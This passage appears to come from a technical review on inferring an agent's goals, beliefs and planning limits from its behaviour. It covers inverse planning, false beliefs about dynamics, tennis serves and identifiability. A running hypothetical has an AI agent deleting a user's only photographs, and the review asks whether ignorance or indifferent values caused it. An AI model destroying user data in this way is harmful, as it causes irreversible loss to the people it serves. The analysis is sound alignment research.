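The limited-search observer's inferences also look more like people's. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal at intervals during ten episodes, six of which involved a detour or a failure. Their answers correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search observer's and at 0.51 with the better-informed softmax observer's. In one episode, the agent turned back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. People changed their guess from yellow to blue, and so did the limited-search observer. The softmax observer still favoured yellow because it assumes random action noise, which makes undoing a few steps fairly likely whatever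 the goal.

### Mistaken goals, plans and movements

Someone who turns back for their keys right after leaving the house seems to have made a slip, while someone who turns back only at the bus stop seems to have failed to plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the limited-search agent to cover both kinds of mistake, and a third in which the agent temporarily confuses its goal with a similar one.

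Mistakes can arise in the agent's goal, its plan or its actions. At every step there is a small probability that the goal changes to a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and the same probability that a mistaken goal changes back. This kind of mistake is not a difference in values, since the agent wanted to spell "pear" all along. Plans can go wrong because the agent's search is limited. There is also a small probability that the agent carries out a random action instead of the one it planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

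Alanqary and colleagues showed people 16 episodes in the gem maze and 16 in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. People guessed the goal as each episode unfolded. Alanqary and colleagues compared these guesses with the full model, with versions that lacked one kind of mistake, and with a softmax model. After exclusions, the first experiment had 18 participants and the second had 27. The full model correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words, higher than for any alternative.

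In one episode, the agent's goal is the red gem, but it wastes its key on the first of two doors. People recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, even though they knew the agent could no longer reach the gem. The full model also inferred red at that point. The softmax model lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem still reachable without a key. In another episode, the agent stacks letters to spell "paer", and people and the full model both inferred that the goal was "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

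The simpler models sometimes did as well or better. In gem episodes where the agent took only a few false steps, models with only action noise fitted people's answers slightly better. The softmax model also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves, which made them look much like slips. An observer can tell bad planning from random error only if the agent follows the bad plan for long enough.

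These experiments tested whether people could identify the goal, which is easier than identifying the mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants about the last two episodes they had seen, 81% noticed a mistake in the gem maze and 70% in the block task. But participants correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. People can evidently infer the goal despite an error without knowing what kind of error it was, but an operator deciding how to fix an agent needs to know the kind of error too.

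The method also cannot discover an unusual goal that is missing from the observer's list. An agent that wanted to spell "paer" would always look like a bad speller. Suppose an observer adds "paer" to the list with a probability of 1 in 1,000, gives "pear" a probability of 1 in 5, and expects 1 in 50 attempts at "pear" to come out as "paer". When the tower reads "paer", the observer is 80% sure that it is a misspelling. If the agent then rebuilds it as "pear", there is hardly any doubt left, because the correction shows that "paer" was a mistake by the agent's own standards. But if the agent walks away from the tower, and only one misspelling in ten goes uncorrected, the probability that it wanted "paer" rises to about 71%.

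*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the fixed list with a much larger space of goals. It describes a demonstrator's intent as a Python program, which can specify subgoals, their order, and constraints such as distances. It tests each candidate program by inverting a robot planner with limits on both its choice of tasks and its movements. The larger space lets an observer recognise a strange goal, but it also provides more ways to explain a clumsy plan as a deliberate choice.

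### Inferring how far an agent searches

Jacob and colleagues infer the amount of computation an agent uses along with its reward. They use planners that can stop at any point and still return an answer. The observer can run such a planner once for 20 steps of search, for example, and record what it would do after each step. Comparing all 20 budgets then takes no more search than running the largest one.

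Jacob and colleagues first tested this on five simulated agents in a maze, with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The method recovered the depths almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The softmax model's estimates of reliability hardly differed between the deepest and shallowest planners. They attribute their method's remaining errors to mistakes about how much the agents valued the different exits, so an observer can know how far an agent looks ahead and still be wrong about what it wants.

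The results for people are less decisive. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, the method inferred that speakers considered how the listener would interpret their words only in the hardest rounds, and that the weakest players never did. Yet it predicted the intended colour no better than a model without such reasoning (82.7% to 84.0%, compared with 83.3%). In chess, it predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% to 43.8% for the best existing way of fitting individual differences. The inferred planning budgets were sensible, rising with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. However, the method assumed that every chess player wanted to win, so it only had to infer the budget.

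How far ahead a person plans may also vary from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of whatever comes later. It then finds the mixture of planning depths that best explains the behaviour in each situation. Near a vehicle, pedestrians appeared to plan less far ahead, while drivers appeared to plan further ahead.

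On episodes held out for testing, the method predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A system that copied people's actions without inferring a reward did better than both, at 69% and 79%. The inferred planning depths were not very stable between training runs. On the highway, estimates of how depth changed near a vehicle correlated at only 0.17 to 0.28 between runs.

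In these tasks, allowing for limited planning improved the predictions much more than it changed the inferred rewards. The rewards learned with limited foresight correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, which is not far from the agreement between repeated runs of a single method.

### Planning in a simplified world

An agent can also save effort by planning with a simplified picture that leaves things out, which psychologists call a construal. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise she can walk through the building, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way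 will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The remedy is to infer the reward R and the simplified dynamics p̃ together:

P(R, p̃ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, p̃) × P(R, p̃)

This has the same form as joint inference of beliefs and desires, except that the belief is now about what actions do. Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the damage from leaving out p̃. A machine that learns from Alice while assuming the true dynamics p, and another that allows for her construal, can end up with policies whose values on the real task differ by as much as

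γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × max Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − p̃(s′ | s, a)|

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size, the sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum is over states and actions. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, suppose Alice's picture puts 5 percentage points of probability on the wrong outcome. The sum is then 0.1 and the possible difference is 9, in a task where no policy can earn more than 10. This is a worst case, and most tasks will be more forgiving.

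Rane and colleagues tested the idea with mazes in which some blocks have passable notches that an agent may overlook. In the hardest case, the agent preferred a pink goal but reached it in one of three mazes, because in the other two the way in was through a notch. A reward-only model assigned a high probability to a preference for the yellow goal. A joint model, which also inferred the agent's construal, correctly inferred a preference for pink, as did 70% of the 100 human participants. In each of the other three cases, 98% or 99% of participants were right. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with the reward-only model, but each correlation rests on four cases, so the hardest case is better evidence.

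A construal is close to a false belief, but an agent can respond differently to higher stakes depending on which it has. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who chooses which objects to include in a plan. The driver weighs the value of the resulting behaviour against the number of objects included, with an added bias towards or away from each type of object. In a simple driving world, a driver with a moderate bias against attending to ice drives over one icy patch but avoids a second. A driver with a strong bias drives over both and risks hitting parked cars, as would a driver who had never heard of ice.

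Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 journeys. They recovered biases about traffic cones, which carried a penalty of 10 if hit, more accurately than biases about parked cars, which carried a penalty of 100. With a penalty that high, even a driver inclined to overlook parked cars will usually include them in the plan, so the bias rarely shows. The observer also knew each driver's penalty for a collision. Without that knowledge, a driver who overlooks a cone would be hard to distinguish from one who doesn't mind hitting it.

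Some models include several of these limits at once. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) compares families of inverse methods by the kinds of error they allow an agent to make. Its own model has separate parameters for the agent's beliefs, biased updating of those beliefs, and limits on the complexity of its decisions. A model with that many parameters can represent nearly any explanation of a bad action, so an observer needs evidence that bears on one parameter but not the others.

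### Difficulty and thinking time as evidence

Task difficulty can help distinguish limited planning from unusual goals, because errors from shallow search become more common as the agent has to look further ahead, while errors from unusual goals don't necessarily increase.

In this version of the deleted-folder example, the photographs disappear only after a chain of events. Deleting the folder might, for example, trigger a sync that removes the copies on the user's phone. The short-sighted agent traces each link in the chain with probability 0.8 and stops at the first one it misses. It almost never deletes the folder if it foresees the loss. Otherwise, it values deleting at 1, and at β = 2 it deletes 88% of the time. The ignorant and indifferent agents trace the whole chain, but the ignorant agent is nearly sure that there is a backup, and the indifferent agent cares little about the photographs.

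| Links in the chain | Short-sighted agent deletes | Ignorant agent deletes | Indifferent agent deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 43% | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 79% | 73% | 73% |

An observer who saw only the ten-link case could barely tell the three agents apart. Shorter chains let the observer identify the short-sighted agent, but the ignorant and indifferent agents behave the same at every length. Varying the difficulty of a task can therefore show whether poor planning was the problem, but if it wasn't, the observer still has to decide between false beliefs and bad values.

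Gaps in knowledge or unusual goals can also make errors rise with difficulty. If an agent has a 20% chance of not knowing each fact in the chain, its errors will rise in the same way as the short-sighted agent's. Longer chains often take more time to play out, so an agent that cares less about later losses will also delete more often. The observer can rule out this second explanation by adding links without adding delay.

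With more time to think, a short-sighted agent can trace more links, so it should delete less often. Extra time doesn't help an agent that lacks a fact, unless it can use the time to look the fact up. It doesn't help an indifferent agent either, and an agent actively pursuing a harmful goal may get better at it. The chess results are consistent with this, since the inferred budgets rose when players had longer to move. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people plan less deeply, and suggest using time pressure to test their own estimates of depth. They also cite evidence that people may stop exploring a line of action once it runs into a large loss, which an observer could mistake for an exaggerated dislike of losses.

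Easy tasks may reveal nothing about planning depth. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that look one, two or three steps ahead in a branching tree of hidden rewards. The agents uncover rewards, losing 1 point for each one uncovered, and then choose a path. In trees with two levels, all three kinds of agent behaved the same, so an observer could identify the depth only a third of the time, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 60% with three levels and 72% with six. The deepest trees gave the most information in total, but smaller ones often gave more per reward uncovered.

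Researchers have started to vary difficulty for language models too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. The model chose the best move less often as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Changes that kept the difficulty the same, such as rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping its start and goal, had no significant effect.

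We would expect this pattern from an agent that wants to reach the goal but has limited ability, though the limit may not be in planning. The prompt contained the whole map, but when Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's internal activations, they found only a coarse representation of the maze. The model may therefore have misread the larger maps as well as planned badly on them, in which case some of its errors came from false beliefs.

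Another test by Arghal and colleagues produced errors that difficulty doesn't explain. In some mazes, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the maze became easier and the key useless, but the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67% of the time. The model may have believed it would need the key, or it may have acquired a tendency to collect keys for their own sake, and its route would be the same either way.

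## How can an observer detect that an agent misunderstands how the world works?

An agent that walks to a closed noodle shop has a false belief about the state of the world. A language model that collects a key it has no use for may have a more general false belief about the dynamics, meaning what its actions lead to. For example, it may be wrong about what it takes to finish a maze.

The agent that deleted the photographs could have made either mistake. It may have thought that this folder had a backup. Or it may have known that there was no backup but believed that the delete command moves files to a bin, from which the user can restore them, when in fact it erases them. If q now stands for the agent's probability that files go to the bin, deleting is still worth 1 − (1 − q)L, and an observer can't tell from the deletion alone which mistake the agent made. But a false belief about a backup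 affects only one folder, and the agent can correct it by looking, whereas a false belief about the delete command affects every task in which the agent deletes anything. An observer may therefore be able to learn the belief about the command in one task and use it to explain the agent's behaviour in another.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

In the method from *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), an observer watches the agent on tasks whose goals the observer already knows, and works out which dynamics would make the agent's actions sensible. The observer can then use those dynamics to infer the agent's goal in a new task, or to correct the agent's commands.

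Suppose a person steers a cart along a track with two buttons, and the observer knows which end she wants to reach. She values the button she thinks is better at 2 more than the other, so at β = 1 she presses it 88% of the time. When she wants to go left, she is 7.4 times as likely to press the right-hand button if she has the buttons confused as if she understands them. An observer who starts 1% sure that she has them confused will be 97% sure after four such presses. The observer needs to know her goal to draw this conclusion, because someone who understood the buttons and wanted to go right would press the same one.

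For longer tasks, Reddy and colleagues put T, the dynamics the person believes in, into the formula for the value of an action:

Q_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

V_i(s) = log Σ exp(Q_i(s, a))

Each task i has its own known reward R_i, but T is the same in all of them. V_i is a smoothed version of the highest Q_i available in state s. The observer searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable under softmax choice. It fits T using only the states and the actions taken in them, because an action's outcome may not be what the person expected.

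A single task is not enough, because whatever the person did, the observer could explain it by supposing that she expected that action to take her straight to the target. Adding tasks with other targets makes such an explanation harder to find, because the same beliefs then have to explain actions aimed in different directions. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T, so that a person could be wrong about which action has which effect but could expect only effects that some available action really has.

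The researchers first tested the method on simulated users whose false beliefs they had chosen. In a grid of 49 squares, the users had scrambled controls, so that "left" might move them down. The recovered beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. In another simulation, arrow keys controlled a point's acceleration, but the user believed that the keys controlled its velocity and that inertia did not exist. This user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The method recovered both parts of the false belief from 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each.

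Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer the rewards of a user with scrambled controls. Standard IRL failed because it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics. It succeeded once they gave it the user's beliefs, which they had inferred from the known tasks. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than IRL with the previously inferred beliefs.

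### The lunar lander

Twelve people also played *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down gently between two flags. The rules set the goal, and each of nine landing sites was a separate task. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. Reddy and colleagues generated 100 random versions of the game's physics and modelled the players' beliefs as the mixture of these that best explained their unassisted play. That mixture described a slower game with weaker forces than the real one. Players used their thrusters as though they underestimated gravity, and they often crashed.

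When an assisted player pressed a key, the system calculated where the craft would go under the slower physics. It then issued the command that would bring the craft closest to that outcome under the real physics. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, but this increase was not statistically significant.

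The improvement does not prove that players had a false belief about the physics. They may have known how fast the craft would fall but been unable to react in time, in which case their play would also have suited a slower game. With assistance, the craft moved 30% more slowly on average and players increased their actions from 18 to 84 a minute, so the assistance may have worked partly by giving them more time. Reddy and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people may know the true physics but plan with a simplified picture of it. Their method assumes that people plan nearly optimally given their beliefs, so it has to represent any limit on planning as a false belief.

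Researchers can check such inferences more directly if they know what people believe. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 102 people to move a character past a virtual robot to a given square. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the character. Participants learned in advance which of these it would do, and had to predict its move in a sample position before they could start. Their movements revealed something about what they expected the robot to do, but the inference was noisy. Because everyone had been told the truth, the experiment did not test whether an observer can infer a false belief.

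### Inferring rewards and dynamics together

Often there are no tasks with a known goal, and the observer has to infer rewards and believed dynamics from the same behaviour. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, describe this problem with three unknowns: the agent's reward function R, the dynamics it believes in, P_A, and the real dynamics, P. Each step of a recorded path contributes

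π(a | s; R, P_A) × P(s′ | s, a)

to the path's probability. The agent's choices depend on R and P_A, but what happens next depends only on P. A false belief is a difference between P_A and P.

In their experiments, however, the agent's beliefs about how the world works are correct. A simulated traveller crosses a landscape based on satellite images, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 in the open and 0.3 in forest. The traveller knows these probabilities, so its detours are evidence that forest is hard to cross, even where the observer has never seen it try. With few demonstrations, the joint method estimated both rewards and dynamics more accurately than methods that estimated the dynamics from the observed moves alone. But if the traveller wrongly believed that forest was hard to cross, an observer using this method could come to believe it too.

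Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior that lets the observer assume the agent's beliefs are only roughly accurate. The observer looks for the reward R and believed dynamics P̂ that give the highest total, over all recorded steps, of

log π(a | s; R, P̂) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

The term with π is higher when R and P̂ explain the agent's choices well. The term with λ is higher when P̂ fits what actually happened, and a larger λ gives that fit more weight.

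Suppose a gambler pays 1 each time she pulls a lever, and the lever pays out on 3 of 10 pulls. If she thinks the chance of a payout is 0.9 and values the prize at 2, a pull is worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 to her. If she thinks the chance is 0.3 and values the prize at 6, a pull is also worth 0.8. She would make the same choices in both cases, so the observer has to rely on the prior to tell them apart. At λ = 0.001 the prior makes almost no difference, at λ = 0.5 it favours the accurate belief by about 175 to 1, and at λ = 10 it practically rules out the false one. If she is overconfident, a high λ will lead the observer to conclude that she values the prize at 6 when she actually values it at 2.

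Wei and colleagues tested the prior on 100 paths taken by an expert crossing a 5 × 5 grid to a goal in the top right corner. With λ = 0.001, the method put only 21% of the reward on the goal and scattered the rest, some of it several squares away. It also inferred dynamics with impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. Those dynamics made the goal easier to reach, so the method was explaining the expert's choices partly by attributing false optimism to it. With λ at 0.5 and 10, the goal's share rose to 43% and 41% respectively, most of the rest went to adjacent squares, and the impossible moves became less common.

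The expert in this test knew the grid, so the prior was correct. The prior also gives little information about moves that the observer never saw. For those, a high λ leads the method towards pessimistic dynamics, in which departing from the expert's behaviour turns out badly. This pessimism isn't evidence of what the expert believed, but it helps when training a robot from a few demonstrations. The method's two versions outperformed existing methods in six of nine tests with simulated walking and hopping robots.

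### Foraging with a wrong picture of the world

An animal looking for food may be unsure where the food is and wrong about how quickly it comes back. Inverse rational control infers the animal's assumptions about the world together with its rewards and penalties. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) designed the method for neuroscience experiments on animals, but in *Inverse Rational Control* they tested it on a simulated agent whose assumptions they could set.

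The agent moves between two boxes and a resting place in the middle. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random. Each box displays one of five colours, and redder colours make food more likely, but the colours overlap enough that the agent can't rely on them alone. Food is worth 1 to the agent, pressing a button to open a box costs 0.3, each of the two steps between the boxes costs 0.2, and resting in the middle earns 0.2. After opening a box, the agent knows that it is empty. The agent understands how the task works but has the numbers wrong:

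| | True value | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance per step that food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance per step that food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Settings that determine the colours | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.66 |

(The further apart the colour settings are, the more the colours reveal, so the agent trusts them too much.)

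The observer sees the colours and the agent's actions, but not its beliefs, assumptions or costs. It guesses the assumptions and costs, and uses this guess to infer what the agent probably believed about each box at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the agent's actions more probable given those beliefs, and repeats the inference and adjustment until the fit stops improving. Wu and colleagues report that this recovered the agent's assumptions, rewards and costs.

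The timing of the agent's actions helps to show why an observer can detect a misunderstanding. Two steps after the agent empties box 1, and ignoring the colours, the chance that the box contains food is 27%, but the agent thinks it is 34%. Counting only the next press, the agent thinks opening the box is worth the cost of 0.3, when it is really a small loss. An observer who saw the agent press then and assumed it knew the true rates would have to conclude that pressing cost it less than 0.27. After a long wait, the chance of food is 75%, but the agent thinks it is only 67%. The agent is therefore too keen to open a box soon after emptying it and not keen enough later, whereas a low cost of pressing would make it keener at both times.

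The method assumes that the agent understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about the numbers. If a real animal believed that food moved from one box to the other, the method would still produce the rates and costs that best imitated that belief. The method also assumes that the experimenter sees everything the animal sees.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), which Rawat and Rust cite, could treat the players' goal as known because few people would dispute that a professional tennis player serves to win. The study analysed ten pairings of elite male players, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic. In a service game, one player serves every point and needs at least four points and a lead of two to win. He can aim each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. The dynamics here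 are the chances that a serve in each direction lands in and that the server then wins the rally. These chances may depend on the score and on where he aimed his recent serves.

Anderson and colleagues estimated the real chances from the results of the serves and worked out what a player would have to believe for his choices to make sense. A player who wants to win and mixes all three directions must think they are about equally good, since otherwise he would always choose the best one. According to the results, they often were not equally good. If the receiver did not adapt, the best choice of directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 92%.

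The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the observer assumes the player thinks. Anderson and colleagues compared players who plan to win the whole service game, the current point, or only the current serve. The table shows how often a server won, how often he would expect to win under the beliefs inferred for two of these planners, and how often he could win with the best strategy.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Expected, if he plans for the game | Expected, if he plans for the point | Best strategy |
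|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 71% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 72% | 87% |

Assuming that players plan for the whole game makes them look too pessimistic about their serves. A model that plans for the whole game fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. Planning for the point fitted best for four pairings, and planning for the serve fitted best for three. For the other two, a statistical description of the serves fitted better than all three planning models.

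Anderson and colleagues conclude, however, that the players win less often than they could mainly because they have false beliefs about which serves work, not because they plan short-sightedly. With accurate beliefs, Andy Murray could win 86.0% of his service games against Djokovic by planning one point at a time, and planning for the whole game would raise that only to 86.9%.

Other researchers have found little sign of a mistake. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates closely matched the theory, which predicts that a player who mixes serve directions is equally likely to win the point with each. Anderson and colleagues argue that earlier tests hid differences by pooling serves, and that the differences appear after accounting for the player's recent serves. In their own data, doing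 so raised the number of pairings with significant differences in the chance of winning a point from two to nine. But when they tested directly whether recent serves affected the results of later ones, they found a significant effect in only two of the ten pairings. They suggest that receivers may shift position and cancel the effect. There may also be little effect to find, and the players' beliefs may be more accurate than they appear.

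Even winning the current game may not be exactly what the server wants. He may use a weaker serve now and then to stop the receiver from anticipating his best one later in the match. He could know exactly how well each serve works, but an observer who assumed that he cared only about this game would conclude that he had misjudged them.

### When the assumed goal is wrong

Each of these methods holds part of the explanation fixed, as any inference from behaviour alone must. Reddy and colleagues fix the agent's goal, as do Anderson and colleagues. Herman and colleagues' experiments assume that the agent's beliefs are true, and Wu and colleagues fix the structure of the agent's beliefs. If the fixed part is wrong, the observer will distort the rest of the explanation to fit the behaviour.

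At β = 2, the indifferent agent (q = 0, L = 0.5) deletes the photographs 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that L = 10 will infer q = 0.95 from this rate, and conclude that the agent cared about the photographs but thought they would go to the bin. Watching more deletions will only make the observer more confident of this. An observer who assumes that the agent knows what the delete command does will make the opposite mistake, and conclude that an ignorant agent is indifferent.

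Known-goal tasks are therefore risky when the observer doubts the agent's values. They work better when an agent that misunderstands the world and an agent that doesn't care about the user would want the same thing. Suppose the agent will soon need a file to finish its own task. If it knows deletion is permanent, it will keep the file, however little it cares about the user's photographs. If it deletes the file to free space and later looks for it in the bin, it probably believed that deleted files could be recovered.

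## Can different beliefs and values produce exactly the same behaviour?

Different beliefs and values can produce identical behaviour, even when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans. In the deleted-folder example, suppose the observer knows that β = 2 and that the agent values the freed space at 1. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to a backup existing, and L the loss it attaches to destroying an only copy. Deleting is then worth 1 − (1 − q)L to the agent, so q and L affect its choice only through the product (1 − q)L.

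This product is 0.5 for both the ignorant agent and the indifferent one, so both delete with probability 0.731. Anything the observer sees is equally probable under either explanation, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. An observer who began at even odds and watched the agent deal with a million such folders would know the product to about two decimal places, but would still consider the two explanations equally likely.

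Many other agents fit too. One gives a backup a 50% chance (q = 0.5) and values the loss at 1 (L = 1), and another is 99% sure of a backup and values the loss at 50. All of them lie on the curve L = 0.5 / (1 − q). Where q is below 0.5, L is below 1, so the agent would want to delete the folder even if it knew this was the only copy, and its values are misaligned. Where q is above 0.5, the agent would want to keep the folder if it knew this was the only copy, so it is ignorant. Both kinds of agent fit the behaviour equally well.

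Researchers call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Here the product of the belief and the value is identifiable, but neither factor is on its own.

### Bets and the value of the prize

An observer might try to measure the belief separately by offering the agent a bet, such as one that gives it an extra unit of disk space only if a backup exists. The bet is worth 0.95 to the ignorant agent and nothing to the indifferent one, so their choices should differ. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage built the modern theory of subjective probability on this idea between the 1930s and the 1950s. In Savage's version, a person whose choices between bets are consistent enough acts as if she had one probability for each state of the world and one utility for each prize.

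But this method assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by a serious illness and may recover within a year. She would enjoy extra money more if he recovered. Suppose a ticket paying $100 if he recovers is worth as much to her as $60 paid in either case. An observer who assumes that money always matters equally to her will infer that she gives him a 60% chance of recovering. If money would matter three times as much to her after a recovery, the same valuation means she gives him a 33% chance.

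Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a one-line proof that it affects every choice the person could make. Let b(s) be her probability for state s, let u_s be her utility in that state, and let f(s) be what an option gives her there. For any other probabilities b′(s), none of them zero,

Σ b(s) × u_s(f(s)) = Σ b′(s) × [b(s) / b′(s)] × u_s(f(s))

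The right-hand side describes a person with different beliefs, whose utility in each state is b(s) / b′(s) times the original. She gives every option the same expected utility as the first person, so no number of choices can distinguish them. The proof assumes that she maximises expected utility and that her utilities may vary from state to state. An observer who rules out that variation can infer a single belief from the choices, but cannot tell from the choices whether ruling it out was correct.

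Baccelli retells an example, due to Schervish and others, in which it is hard to rule out that the value of money varies with the event being bet on. Someone doesn't mind whether she wins a sum of money if an event happens or the same sum if it doesn't, which suggests that she gives the event a 50% chance. But suppose there is a second currency, which will be worth the same as the first if the event happens and twice as much if it doesn't. If an observer offers her bets in the second currency and treats its value as constant, she appears to give the event a one in three chance. The observer can't tell from her choices which currency keeps the same value whether or not the event happens.

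In the folder example, the ignorant agent is 95% sure there is a backup and values space at 1 and the loss at 10. The formula above gives it a twin that is 95% sure there is no backup. The twin values space at 19 if a backup exists and at about 0.05 if not, and it values the loss at about 0.53. Deleting is worth 0.5 to both agents, and they also agree about every bet.

The twin's beliefs are very different, but its values are not misaligned. The formula multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number, so it never changes which outcome the agent prefers within that state. If told there was no backup, the twin would prefer to keep the photographs, but its preference is weaker, so at β = 2 it would still delete them 28% of the time. An observer who could see the agent's choices among all possible bets might therefore never learn its beliefs, but could still learn what it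 would prefer if it knew the truth. The observer would need to see choices between options whose results differ only if there is no backup, and an agent that only deletes folders or leaves them alone never faces such a choice.

### When choices do reveal beliefs

The proof works because a person who maximises expected utility gives each state the same weight in every decision. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, calls this a knife-edge case. Suppose a woman buying health insurance has no idea how likely she is to be injured, and judges each policy by whichever outcome would be worse for her. She will buy cover until she expects to be equally well off injured or healthy, so an observer can infer from the amount she buys how her utilities in the two states compare. In models like this, the weight on a state depends on the option, so no single rescaling works for all options.

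Baccelli proves a similar result but is less optimistic about it. The result assumes that utilities can depend on the state, but not on the option as well. The inferred beliefs may also include the person's dislike of uncertainty, which is not a belief. The result doesn't help with an agent that makes softmax choices based on expected value, because such an agent uses the same probabilities for every option.

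Mononen gives an example of why the difference matters. People who don't wear seat belts may need more comfortable ones, or they may need to learn that careful drivers have accidents too.

In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called the difficulty serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas proposes getting around it by asking about a second fact that the person has no stake in once she knows the first. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial, and his wife knows that he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. The observer offers her bets on which he received, first with all bets void unless he recovers, then with all bets void unless he remains paralysed. Within each set of bets, her husband's health is the same whichever side wins, so money is worth the same to her either way.

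Suppose the bets show that she would give the drug a probability of 2/3 if he recovered and 1/3 if he did not. Her overall probability x that he recovers must then satisfy

(2/3)x + (1/3)(1 − x) = 1/2

so x = 1/2. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers on the placebo is (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3, which is also what she believed before the trial. The observer has now measured her belief without assuming that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. The method needs other assumptions instead. She must think that the drug makes a difference, and she must not care which treatment he had once she knows the outcome, as she might if the drug had side effects. Tsakas argues that these are easier to defend, and that an observer can choose the second fact to make them plausible.

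### More unknowns than observations

An agent that makes a series of choices gives the observer more to watch, but it also has more beliefs and values to infer. Rawat and Rust make this point by counting. In a small Markov decision process with three states and two actions, the policy contains just three free numbers, namely the probability of the first action in each state. The explanation contains many more:

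| Part of the explanation | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Rewards, one for each action in each state | 6 |
| Believed dynamics, two for each action in each state | 12 |
| Discount factor | 1 |

Each action can lead to three states, but the three probabilities add up to 1, so the third follows from the other two. The observer must infer nineteen unknowns from three numbers. Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true and that its discount factor is known removes thirteen unknowns, but leaves six rewards to infer from the same three numbers.

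Under softmax choice, the policy depends only on the differences between the values of the actions in each state. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state therefore leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer can never learn that number. There is one such number for each of the three states, which accounts for the missing three.

### Different rewards, same policy

Not every change to the rewards leaves the policy alone. A reward affects the states that lead up to it as well as the state where the agent receives it, so the changes have to balance. Pick any number h(s) for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward:

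r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

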